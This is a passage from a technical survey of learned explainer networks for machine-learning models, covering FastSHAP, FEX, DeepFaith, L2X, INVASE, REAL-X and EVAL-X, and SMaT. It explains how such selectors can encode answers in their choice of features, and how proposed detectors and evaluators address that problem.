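A developer who wants to know which features the model uses in its computation can train FastSHAP with the marginal rule, but this requires many model runs for each value of v. Jethani and colleagues tested the surrogate, the marginal rule and fixed replacement values on marketing data with 17 features. FastSHAP worked with all three, and slower methods needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 model evaluations to match it.

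The surrogate's errors carry over into the explanations, and comparing FastSHAP with KernelSHAP does not reveal them when both use the same surrogate. The main tabular experiments used KernelSHAP with the surrogate to produce the reference explanations, so the results show how well the explainer network estimates Shapley values for the surrogate's outputs, not how well the surrogate represents the explained model.

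### What the theorem guarantees

Jethani and colleagues prove that, if the scores satisfy the constraint, the network with the lowest possible loss outputs exact Shapley values for almost every input in the data distribution. This holds because, for each input and class, the loss is KernelSHAP's regression problem, whose only solution is the Shapley values.

To reach this optimum, training would need unlimited data, perfect optimization and a network expressive enough to represent the solution. A large enough network can come arbitrarily close to the solution if the Shapley values change continuously with the input, as they do when the surrogate is an ordinary neural network. If the explained model is a decision tree and v comes from the marginal rule, the Shapley values can be discontinuous, and this argument no longer applies.

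The theorem does not cover inputs outside the training distribution. If a bank's data includes no applicants over 70, the network's explanations for such applicants don't affect its loss, so they could be anything. Rare inputs have a milder form of this problem. If a group makes up one input in a thousand, a squared error of 1 on every input in the group adds only 0.001 to the average loss. KernelSHAP doesn't have this weakness because it fits each input separately, but its explanations could still be wrong if it relies on a surrogate trained on few such inputs.

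### Accuracy on tabular data

Jethani and colleagues explained neural networks and boosted trees with small explainer networks of two or three layers. Using reference explanations for held-out inputs, they counted how many model evaluations slower methods needed to become as accurate as a single pass of the explainer:

| Method | Evaluations needed on news, census and bankruptcy data |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
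| KernelSHAP with paired subsets | 250–1,000 |
| Random orderings | 300–1,000 |
| Random orderings, chosen to offset each other's errors | 200–500 |

The fairest comparison is with the best slow method, which needed a few hundred evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. With more evaluations, the slow method becomes more accurate than FastSHAP, whose accuracy is fixed once training ends.

The absolute errors in the ablation experiments were small for each feature but not always small in total. On the census data, the average error per feature was about 0.7 percentage points of predicted probability. On the bankruptcy data, it was about 0.25 points, but the errors added up to 24 points over 96 features. Such errors could easily change the order of minor features. For images, Jethani and colleagues could not compute reference Shapley values, so they tested the explanations by removing image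 regions instead.

### Explaining models of physical fields

FastSHAP's network outputs a fixed number of scores, which is a problem when the number of input features varies. A model of airflow, for example, may receive measurements at 64 points for one input and 1,024 for another. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to *neural operators*, which are networks that accept data on different grids. Its explainer outputs a density over space, and integrating this density over a region gives that region's score. Training uses FastSHAP's loss, with any gap between the sum of the scores and the required total divided among the regions in proportion to their area.

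For a model of the one-dimensional Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid, OperatorSHAP's scores had a median correlation with the reference of 0.995 at 64 points, 0.985 at 256 and 0.900 at 1,024. KernelSHAP's correlation, given 1,024 to 2,048 model runs, fell from 0.999 at 64 points to 0.050 at 1,024. IntGrad, which averages gradients along a path, did better than OperatorSHAP on this task, with 0.958 at 1,024 points. But when explaining a yes-or-no decision based on the prediction, IntGrad gave every point a score of zero, because the gradient of a threshold is zero almost everywhere. OperatorSHAP still reached a correlation of 0.831. Training OperatorSHAP saved model evaluations only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the slower method it was compared with.

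In a test on a model of advection, where a fluid simply carries a quantity along, the correct explanation for the true physics is a single point upstream. The explainer marked that point but gave an even higher score to the location of the prediction itself. Stiller and colleagues attribute this to connections in the explained model that pass the local value straight to the output. If so, the explanation is faithful to a flawed model. But the explainer has the same kind of architecture, so it might have produced the high score itself. Running a slow explainer on the same prediction could show which is true.

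### FEX and the reward for small masks

In *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (2025), Pan, Moniz and Chawla introduce FEX, an explainer designed not to depend on any other explanation method. They write that relying on pseudo-labels from SHAP limits FastSHAP's accuracy. Their description of the training is wrong, since FastSHAP uses no stored explanations, but FastSHAP does adopt the Shapley value's definition of credit, while FEX uses its own.

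If a mask keeps K features and the explained model outputs f for the masked input, FEX credits each kept feature with f/K. A feature's score is the sum of these credits over all masks that keep it. This score is proportional to the probability that a random mask keeps the feature when masks are drawn in proportion to f/K.

Since there are too many masks to list, FEX uses a simpler distribution in which each feature i is kept independently with probability λᵢ. The explainer network outputs these probabilities, and they serve as the scores. Training aims to maximize the average reward

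J = average of f/K over masks drawn with the probabilities λ

A mask either keeps a feature or removes it, so no gradient passes through the choice. FEX therefore uses a *policy gradient*, a technique from reinforcement learning:

∇J = average of ∇ log q(m) · ( f/K − V )

Here q(m) is the probability of drawing mask m, and V is the average reward for the input, as estimated by a second network. The update makes masks with an above-average reward more likely. It requires only the explained model's outputs. FEX also limits the size of each update with a standard method called PPO.

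The full loss to minimize is

−L_PPO − 10⁻⁵ · H + 0.5 · L_V + L_KL

where L_PPO is the PPO version of the reward objective, H is the entropy of the masks and L_V is the error of the network that estimates V. The published formula has a plus sign before L_PPO, but minimizing that would reduce the reward. L_KL ties the average level of the scores for each class to that class's predicted probability. Without it, the explainer gave much the same explanation for "golden retriever" and "Siamese cat" in an image of both. With it, the scores partly reflect how likely a class is, as well as which patches matter.

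The objective does not match the definition. Pan and colleagues argue that raising the average reward moves the simple distribution towards the one that defines the scores, but the average reward is highest when all the probability goes to the single best mask. Take a loan model whose output is 0.3 if the applicant has a good income, plus 0.7 if the applicant has a guarantor or a large deposit, and an applicant with all three:

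| Score | Income | Guarantor | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, with absent features set to "no" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| FEX's definition | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Highest average reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping only the guarantor gives a reward of 0.7, while keeping everything gives 1/3. Keeping only the deposit also gives 0.7, so training could settle on either one. The user would then learn nothing about income or whichever of the two features was dropped. In FEX's experiments, training lasted one pass through the data, and the additional loss terms also affect the scores, so the scores may not reach 0 or 1. But their meaning then depends on when training stops.

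Pan and colleagues tested FEX on an image classifier. They masked patches in order of importance and averaged the classifier's accuracy over the masking steps. To test plausibility, they also measured how much the high-scoring patches overlapped with the labelled object. The AttLRP method is designed for this type of classifier.

| | FEX, 1.3 million images | FEX, 50,000 | FastSHAP, 50,000 | AttLRP | Random scores |
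|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, top patches masked first (lower is better) | 0.322 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.365 | 0.635 |
| Accuracy, bottom patches masked first (higher is better) | 0.730 | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.709 | 0.579 |
| Overlap with object (higher is better) | 0.659 | 0.469 | 0.481 | 0.652 | 0.324 |

With the same number of training images, FEX beats FastSHAP only when the top patches are removed first. This would fit a reward that favors small groups of strong patches and does little to order the rest. FEX also leads in the other two rows, but with 26 times as much training data. Pan and colleagues say FastSHAP was too slow to train on the full dataset. That gives FEX a practical advantage, but it leaves open which objective is better with equal data at that scale. Network choice explains little of the difference, since FastSHAP used a U-Net and FEX scored 0.335 and 0.713 on the two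 masking tests with one too.

### DeepFaith and the ten metrics

Researchers have proposed many faithfulness metrics, which often give conflicting results. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to derive one training objective from ten of these metrics. Four remove sets of features and measure the correlation between each set's total score and the resulting change in output. The other six remove or add features in order of importance and track the output.

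DeepFaith turns the correlation into a loss. For a removed set I, let Δ(I) be the size of the change in output. The network e minimizes

L_LC = −average over x of corr( Σ e(x)ᵢ , Δ(I) )

where the sum covers the features in I and the correlation runs across many sets I. The correlation doesn't change if all scores double, so the scores cannot tell a user how many points a feature contributes. If Δ is the absolute change, as in one of the options that Guo and colleagues give, they also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

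In their theory, Guo and colleagues assume that some explainer achieves the highest possible correlation for every input and every collection of removed sets. Such an explainer is optimal on the four correlation metrics almost by definition, and they prove that its ranking is also optimal on the other six. Although they only assume that this explainer exists, they claim to have established its existence, and they repeat the claim in the conference version, *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability* (2026). Its abstract describes the objective as free from assumptions about the explained model.

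The loan model above shows that the supposition can fail. According to the proof, the ideal scores must put removed sets in the right order, so that a set with a higher total never causes a smaller change. For the applicant with all three features, the changes include:

| Features removed | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.3 |
| Guarantor | 0 |
| Income and deposit | 0.3 |
| Guarantor and deposit | 0.7 |

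Removing income alone matters more than removing the guarantor alone, so income needs the higher score. But when the deposit is also missing, removing the guarantor matters more, so the guarantor needs the higher score. No scores can meet both conditions, so the theorem does not apply to this model, or to any other in which the more important of two features depends on which other features are missing.

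Even without the theorem, the loss can still be used to find scores that are a compromise across sets. With Pearson correlation and all sets weighted equally, the best scores for this applicant are proportional to 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. These are the Banzhaf values for the fall in output, and their correlation with the actual changes is 0.86. On this reading, DeepFaith's objective is close to a known attribution method, except that it doesn't determine the scale of the scores.

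In practice the loss is hard to minimize alone, and the conference slides describe severe oscillation. DeepFaith therefore begins with explanations from existing methods, 14 for images and eight for text and tables. For each input it discards near-duplicates and keeps only explanations that pass a threshold on all ten metrics. A second loss, L_PC, is one minus the similarity between the network's output and a retained explanation. The total is

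α · L_PC + (1 − α) · L_LC

with α falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0 during training. The network first imitates the retained explanations and then tries to improve on them. Several of the 14 image methods use the explained model's gradients, so a developer with access only to outputs would need a different selection.

Guo and colleagues tested the 2025 version on 12 combinations of model and dataset and ranked all methods on each metric. DeepFaith had the best average rank in ten combinations and tied for best in the other two. But its average ranks lay between 1.8 and 4.4, and a method that won on every metric would average 1. The 2025 results therefore do not support the 2026 abstract's claim of consistent wins across all metrics.

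They also trained the network with each loss alone. Here is the average correlation between the total score of a removed set and the change in output, which is what L_LC is meant to raise:

| Data and explained model | Both losses | Only L_PC | Only L_LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey, small network | 0.788 | 0.674 | 0.748 |
| Retina scans, DeiT | 0.217 | 0.032 | 0.101 |
| Film reviews, transformer | 0.162 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
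| ImageNet photographs, DeiT | 0.026 | 0.022 | −0.047 |

Using both losses gives the best result every time, which supports starting from existing explanations. But the correlation is high only on the health survey, which has few features. On ImageNet, the scores of the removed patches barely predict how much the output will change, even after training on that quantity. A random set contains about half of the patches, and the classifier's output on the rest may be too erratic for any scores to predict.

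## Explainers that give away the answer through the features they select

FastSHAP and DeepFaith score every feature. Other explainer networks select a few features and hide the rest, so that the user gets a short list. They usually learn which features to select by relying on a second network, the *predictor*, which predicts the output from the selected features alone. Accurate predictions suggest that the selection contains what matters, but the predictor may be inferring the output from which features are visible rather than from their values. This is the fault, called encoding, that Azzolin and colleagues found in graph networks.

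### L2X and INVASE

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain: An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Model Interpretation*, introduced L2X. Its selector network gives each feature of an input x a weight and uses the weights to draw a set S of at most k features, where the user chooses k. L2X trains the selector and the predictor q together to maximize

average over x and S of Σ p(y | x) · log q(y | x_S)

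The sum runs over the classes y, p(y | x) is the explained model's probability for class y, and x_S is the input with everything outside S hidden. Chen and colleagues derive this objective from mutual information, which measures how much the selected features reduce uncertainty about the output. As with FEX's masks, no gradient passes through the selection, so L2X uses a smooth approximation during training. After training, one pass through the selector gives the weights, and the k features with the largest weights are the explanation.

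INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar introduced in 2019, has no fixed k. Its selector keeps or hides each feature independently, and its objective subtracts a cost λ for each feature kept:

average of [ log q(y | x_S) − λ|S| ]

An easy input can therefore get a shorter explanation than a hard one. INVASE also uses a third network, which takes all features as input, to reduce gradient noise without changing which selector is best. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), L2X learns from the explained model's outputs, while INVASE's approach corresponds to learning from the true labels.

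### A perfect score with an empty explanation

Suppose images are equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and pixels 1 and 2 are black in every image. The selector takes the whole image as input, computes the class, and shows only pixel 1 for class A and only pixel 2 for class B. The predictor outputs A whenever pixel 1 is visible, whatever its color. It is always right, so the average log-probability is 0, the highest possible value. The user sees only a single pixel that is black in every image.

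INVASE's penalty is lower for this code than for a faithful explanation. If 20 pixels of the actual object were enough to identify the class, showing them would also give a log-probability of 0, but the penalty would be 20λ instead of λ. Showing nothing for class A and pixel 1 for class B would reduce the average penalty to λ/2.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this. The best jointly trained selector shows at most one feature if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each extra feature is penalized. Masks can also encode uncertainty, because each one can stand for a different set of class probabilities. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 307,721 masks with at most two visible pixels.

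Joint training permits this because the predictor is trained only on the features the selector chooses. In the example, it receives pixel 1 alone only when the class is A. It therefore learns the probability of the class given both the visible values and the fact that the selector chose them. The selector scores better the more its choice reveals about the class. Chen and colleagues aimed to find the subset whose values best predict the output, but joint training doesn't limit the predictor to those values.

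### Features that only decide which others matter

A subtler form of encoding leaves out part of the reasoning. Jethani and colleagues consider predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level means a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can check the troponin level and then show only the relevant image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so showing the result would add a penalty without improving the prediction, and the user never learns that troponin mattered. Jethani and colleagues call such features *control-flow features* and prove that joint training with a penalty per feature favors leaving them out.

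Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, analyze a small case that shows the size of the effect. Three features a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label copies a if c is 1 and copies b if c is 0, except that it is flipped one time in ten. The table gives the average log-probability of the label for several selectors, assuming perfect predictors:

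| Features shown | Predictor trained with the selector | Predictor that uses only the visible values |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the one that c points to | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Always a | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | −0.69 |

With joint training, dropping c doesn't make predictions worse, so any penalty on the number of features leads the explainer to drop it. A predictor that uses only the visible values does worse without c, because a = 1 alone gives a label of 1 a probability of only 0.7. The jointly trained predictor also uses the fact that a was the feature that counted, which raises the probability to 0.9.

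### REAL-X and EVAL-X

REAL-X, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, never trains the predictor on the selector's choices. Instead, the predictor learns from random subsets R, which keep each feature with probability one half:

- The predictor maximizes the average of log q(y | x_R).
- The selector maximizes the average of log q(y | x_S) − λ|S|, without changing q.

Random subsets include pixel 1 equally often for both classes, so the best prediction from a black pixel 1 is 50% for each class. The pixel code now scores −0.69 instead of 0, and the selector has to find informative values. The two networks can be trained at the same time, as in the main experiments, or the predictor can be trained first. Both approaches gave similar results.

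EVAL-X uses the same idea to test any selector. It trains a separate evaluator on random subsets and measures how well it predicts from the selected features. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues chose for each method the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within five percentage points of the accuracy of a network that saw the whole image, which was 97.8%:

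| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's 11.4% matches the accuracy an evaluator would get by answering "1" for every test image. BASE-X is the most useful comparison because it uses REAL-X's optimization method but trains the two networks jointly. It represented some 1s and 7s with a few pixels or none.

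REAL-X's scores from its own predictor and from the evaluator also differ by seven points. Both models learn the same task from the same kind of random subsets, so if both were perfect they would agree. The selector has probably learned to pick pixels that exploit its own predictor's errors.

On 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the features each one selected showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings are evidence of plausibility, and they fit the EVAL-X results.

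Three synthetic datasets each have 11 features, the last of which is a control-flow feature whose sign decides which of two formulas produces the label. REAL-X selected this feature for every test input, while the jointly trained methods selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE, up to 10.7% of its choices compared with at most 3.1%. Under EVAL-X, REAL-X had the highest AUC for predicting the label on all three datasets, but only by 0.005 to 0.021. A selector can therefore omit a control-flow feature most of the time and still get a good evaluation score.

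### An exact definition of encoding

These experiments identify encoding by its symptoms. Puli and colleagues define it directly. A selection v with visible values x_v encodes if

P(y | x_v, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v)

and this happens for more than a negligible share of inputs. In the pixel example, the two probabilities of class A are 1 and 0.5. In the three-feature example, they are 0.9 and 0.7. If the two sides are always equal, everything the explanation reveals about the label is in its visible values.

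The definition also covers selectors that choose a misleading but persuasive feature. For example, a selector can read the film review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great" and conclude from "not great" that the review is negative. It can then show only "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a bad review, although here it describes the day.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, set a stricter requirement that the selection reveal nothing about the label or the hidden features beyond what the shown values reveal. They prove that a selector meets this requirement if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. A selector that shows a or b depending on a hidden coin toss unrelated to the label would pass the test of Puli and colleagues but fail this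 one, because the choice reveals the toss.

Under the stricter definition, if every combination of feature values is possible, a selector that shows only one feature must choose it without looking at the input, or the choice itself leaks information. A selector that shows several features can tailor its explanation to the input without leaking, by choosing later features based on the values already shown.

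### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues call an evaluation score a *weak detector* if no encoding explanation can achieve the best possible score, and a *strong detector* if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. ROAR, a test that hides the selected features and retrains a predictor on the rest, is neither. In the three-feature example, hiding only the feature that c points to leaves nothing that predicts the label, so the encoding selector gets a perfect score.

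EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, because the encoding selector in the table above scores −0.44, below the best score of −0.33 but above the −0.61 for always showing a. If an explanation may contain only one feature, an encoding selector gets the best EVAL-X score.

REAL-X has the same weakness because it optimizes the same score. In the three-feature example, also showing c raises the score by 0.12, so even with a perfect predictor, REAL-X shows c only if λ is below 0.12. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature in a simulation, it matched the encoding selector on at least 80% of inputs.

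Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information about the label in the choice of features, given their values)

A non-encoding explanation has no penalty, and it scores at least as well on EVAL-X as always predicting the base rates, which scores −0.69 for two equally common classes. A STRIPE-X score below that baseline therefore indicates encoding. In the three-feature example, the information term is 0.10, so any α above about 2.5 gives the encoding selector a score below −0.69. Detecting weaker encoding requires a larger α, and no single value works for every pair of explanations. Puli and colleagues used α = 20 throughout.

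They tested the scores on images made of four patches, two showing a color and two showing a cat or a dog. The color at the top left determines which animal patch gives the label.

| Patches shown | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The color and the animal it points to | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that the color points to | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
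| The one patch that best supports the predicted class | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One patch whose position stands for the class | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

STRIPE-X scores all three encoding selections below −0.69, while EVAL-X ranks two of them above a non-encoding one. When limited to one patch, REAL-X made the third selection in the table on every image.

Encoding also occurs without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence, which determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

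### What depends on a perfect evaluator

The proof that EVAL-X is a weak detector assumes that the evaluator gives the exact probability of the label for every subset, and that selections can be any size. The proof for STRIPE-X also requires an exact measure of the information in the selection. In practice, networks estimate both, and multiplying by 20 magnifies any error. The first selection in the table should have the same score in both columns, but its scores differ by 0.04.

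Errors in the evaluator can let a selector score well with features that carry no information about the label. Puli and colleagues describe a label that depends on only two of four features, while the other two are pure noise. Suppose that a faulty evaluator always predicts 1 when given only the first noise feature and 0 when given only the second. A selector that computes the label and selects the matching noise feature gets a perfect score. Training a selector against a fixed predictor rewards it for finding such errors.

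Jethani and colleagues checked their evaluator, EVAL-X, on the synthetic data by training a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets of 11 features. EVAL-X underestimated the AUC by at most 0.027, and REAL-X still ranked first, although L2X and INVASE swapped places on one dataset. This check is weak evidence that EVAL-X is accurate on images. If each of 784 pixels is visible with probability one half, nearly every training mask shows between 350 and 434 pixels, so EVAL-X is trained on practically none of the small selections it is supposed to score.

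Oosterhuis and colleagues propose SUWR, a method that avoids encoding without needing a perfect evaluator. It makes its first selection without seeing any feature values, then repeatedly decides whether to stop or reveal more, using only the values already visible. It can't hide a feature once it has revealed it, so nothing outside the final selection can have influenced the choice. In a test with ten binary features, they calculated approximately the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit, which proves that they leak, while SUWR stayed within it. On six synthetic datasets with separate test data, SUWR also predicted at least as well as the other four.

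SUWR runs its selector at every step, which is slow if it reveals one pixel at a time. The guarantee also covers only SUWR's own predictor. If a developer trained SUWR to imitate a finished model, the explanation would list everything the imitation used, but the finished model might rely on other features.

### Building and checking a selector

To explain a finished model, a developer should first train the predictor on random subsets of features, using the model's outputs as labels, and then freeze the predictor. The predictor does the same job as FastSHAP's surrogate and has the same limitation, which is that a feature can look informative even if the model doesn't use it. It makes sense to draw the *size* of each subset at random too, so that training includes small selections. The limit on the number of selected features should be high enough to include a control-flow feature along with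 the features it points to. The developer can then use a separately trained evaluator to check whether the selector has exploited the predictor's errors.

The simplest test for encoding is to train a classifier on the mask alone, with all feature values removed. In the pixel example, this classifier would be right every time. But high accuracy doesn't prove encoding. If a selector always shows the troponin level and uses it to choose which scan to show, the mask reveals the troponin result, but the explanation already shows that result. Encoding can also occur when accuracy is low. In the three-feature example, the encoding selector's mask reveals only c, which by itself carries no information about the label.

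A more reliable test compares two predictors on new inputs. One is trained on the selector's masks and the visible values, and the other is the evaluator trained on random subsets. If both were perfect, their average log-probabilities would be equal if and only if the selector does not encode. Accuracy can miss the difference. In the three-feature example, both predictors are right 90% of the time, but their average log-probabilities are −0.33 and −0.44. Since real networks are imperfect, the developer should repeat the comparison with random masks of similar sizes, which cannot encode anything. Any gap with random masks is estimation error, and the selector's gap should be no larger.

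## Meta-learning an explainer from students, tasks and other models

L2X and INVASE can encode the answer in their selections because a second network uses those selections to make its predictions. One way to prevent this is to show a student network the explanations only while it learns to imitate the explained model. During training the student already has the model's outputs, so explanations that only encode those outputs would add nothing. After training it must predict the outputs from the inputs alone, so the explanations are useful only if they helped it learn.

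*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) made this an objective for training explainers. Some earlier explainers, whose students also saw explanations at test time, had learned to signal the label by selecting only punctuation or filler words. The paper's method, SMaT, meta-learns the explainer and leaves the explained model fixed, whereas MATE meta-trains the explained model. Each SMaT explainer works for one model, but other researchers have tried to train explainers that work for classifiers, tasks and datasets not used in training.

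### A student in the inner loop

In SMaT, T is the explained model, S is the student with parameters θ, and E is the explainer with parameters φ. The student also has its own explainer, which computes the same kind of scores from the student's internals. The inner loop minimizes

L_student = L_sim( S(x), T(x) ) + β · L_expl( student's explanation, E(T, x) )

where L_sim is the gap between the student's predictions and the model's, and L_expl is the gap between the two explanations. The outer loop drops the explanations and looks for the φ that minimizes

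average of L_sim( S*(x), T(x) )

on other inputs, where S* is the student that results from training with explainer φ.

Solving this exactly would mean training a new student after every change to φ and differentiating through its entire training. SMaT instead repeats three short steps:

1. Update the student and its explainer by one gradient step on L_student.
2. Take one more such step with a temporary copy of the student.
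3. Compute the copy's L_sim on the outer loop's inputs, update φ with the gradient that passes back through step 2, and discard the copy.

SMaT never resets the student, so the student and the explainer learn together. Fernandes and colleagues found that the temporary step made training more stable.

A one-parameter example shows what the outer loop rewards. Suppose the explained model gives a certain word a weight of 5, but the student's few training examples suggest a weight of 2. If the student's weight is θ and the explainer outputs φ, we can write the student's loss as

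½(θ − 2)² + ½β(θ − φ)²

With β = 1, a step size of 0.25, θ = 2 and φ = 4, the real step moves the student to 2.5 and the temporary step moves the copy to 2.75. The outer loss is ½(2.75 − 5)², and its gradient with respect to φ is (2.75 − 5) · 0.25 = −0.56, so φ rises.

The explainer's weight for the word, φ, keeps rising past the true value of 5 because a fully trained student settles at (2 + φ)/2, which equals 5 only when φ is 8. The explainer overstates the word's weight because the exaggeration cancels the student's error. With β = 5, which Fernandes and colleagues used for attention-based explanations, the best φ would be 5.6.

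### Weighting the attention heads

SMaT's explainer has little room to exaggerate because it can only reweight what the explained model already computes. Transformers, the most common type of language model, contain many *attention heads*, each of which scores how much every position in the input should draw on every other. For each head h, SMaT averages these scores over positions to get one score per word, sʰ, and combines the heads:

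explanation = softmax( Σ λₕ sʰ )

Softmax turns the combined scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The weights λ are all that SMaT learns about the explained model. A small text classifier with 12 layers of four heads each has 48 of these weights.

The weights come from φ through *sparsemax*, a function that, like softmax, produces shares but can set some of them to exactly zero. For example, sparsemax turns (0.9, 0.5, −0.2) into (0.7, 0.3, 0), while softmax gives (0.50, 0.33, 0.17). On a translation quality task with 4,200 training examples, students trained with SMaT explanations had a correlation of 0.863 with the explained model when the weights came from sparsemax. With softmax, the correlation was only 0.744, below the 0.772 of students trained without explanations.

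Once SMaT has learned the weights, an explanation takes only one pass through the explained model. SMaT needs access to the model's internals, as networks that describe a language model's activations in words also do.

### How well the students imitate

Fernandes and colleagues first explained a classifier that judges whether film reviews on IMDB are positive. The table gives the share of unseen reviews on which the student's prediction matched the classifier's, as the median of five students:

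| Explanations during training | 500 reviews (%) | 1,000 (%) | 2,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Gradient × input | 84.8 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| IntGrad | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, average of all heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, last layer only | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| SMaT | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

A student trained on 500 reviews with SMaT did as well as one trained on 2,000 with the best fixed explanation. The comparison slightly favors SMaT because its outer loop also uses the classifier's outputs on additional reviews. These outputs affect the student only through the 48 head weights, so they probably explain little of the gain. The published formulas use the same symbol for the outer loop's data and the final test set, but the experiment had a separate development set, which the outer loop presumably used.

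The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. With 2,250 training images, SMaT raised agreement from 81.2% to 83.1%. With 9,000, it did no better than averaging all the heads.

In the third task, the explained model predicts how good a machine translation is, and simulability is the correlation between the student's predictions and the model's:

| Explanations during training | 2,100 translations | 4,200 | 8,400 |
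|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 0.772 | 0.789 |
| Size of the gradient for each word | 0.807 | 0.854 | 0.864 |
| Attention, average of all heads | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.847 |
| SMaT | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.856 |

The gradient baseline needs no meta-learning, yet it roughly matched SMaT throughout and had the higher median with 8,400 examples. The two methods' interquartile ranges overlap at every size. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the baseline's higher median to random variation in which examples the students received.

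### Why simulability is not faithfulness

The outer loss measures only how well the student does, so it rewards explanations that teach the task as much as those that describe the model. The IMDB results don't show which kind the explainer learned to give. The explained classifier is right on 91% of the test reviews, so a student that predicted every true label would agree with it 91% of the time, even without any information about the classifier. The SMaT student with 500 reviews agrees with it 91.5% of the time. A better test would use only the reviews that the classifier gets wrong, where learning the task doesn't help the student agree with it.

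Suppose a classifier relies on ratings such as "8/10" in the text, and one of its attention heads also picks out words such as "wonderful", which later layers ignore. A student trained on 500 examples may learn more from "wonderful", since it already encodes the word's meaning. SMaT would then give that head a large weight, even though removing the word would not change the classifier's output.

Fernandes and colleagues also compared the explanations with words that people had marked as reasons in film reviews. SMaT reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for averaging all heads and 0.75 for the best single head, chosen using those human labels. For images, three volunteers ranked SMaT's explanations first without knowing which method had produced each one. These are good results for plausibility, but words that people consider good reasons are also useful for teaching sentiment, so an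 explainer could select them even if the classifier does not use them. Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether removing the highlighted words changes the output, and they advise caution about judging explanations by simulability alone.

### Reusing an explainer across classifiers

An explainer that works for several models must rely on something they share. Many image classifiers consist of a large encoder G, which turns an image into a vector called an *embedding*, and a small classifier H, which turns the embedding into class probabilities. Developers often download the encoder and train only H. In *TVE*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) train an explainer for the encoder and add the classifier later.

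For each of the 196 patches in an image, they compute two embeddings. The first, g, comes from the image with only the patch and its neighbours visible. The second, h, comes from the image with everything except those patches visible. The patch's score for class y is

log H(g; y) − log H(h; y)

If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 from a patch and its neighbours alone, and 0.3 from the rest of the image, the patch's score is log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. TVE's explainer network learns to predict the embeddings of both parts of the image, for all patches in a single pass, by minimizing the squared error. Any classifier that uses the same encoder can then turn these embeddings into scores without further training.

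Wang and colleagues call the pair of embeddings a *meta-attribution*, but the training is ordinary regression on precomputed targets, with no inner and outer loop. Methods that copy a slow explainer train the same way, except that here the targets do not depend on any particular classifier.

They trained TVE on ImageNet and tested it with three encoders on three smaller datasets. For comparison they used ViT-Shapley, another explainer network trained only on ImageNet. They also ran TVE with the wrong classifier, a general one trained on ImageNet instead of the one to be explained. Averaged over the nine combinations, the results were:

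| Effect on the prediction | ViT-Shapley | TVE, general classifier | TVE, correct classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing important patches (higher is better) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Removing unimportant patches (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

TVE with the correct classifier beat ViT-Shapley in all 18 comparisons behind these averages. But more than half of the improvement remains when the explanation uses a different classifier from the one it is meant to explain. Much of TVE's success may therefore come from finding the main object, which nearly any competent classifier would rely on. That is less likely to work for a classifier that relies on something odd, such as a watermark, and those are the classifiers users most need explained.

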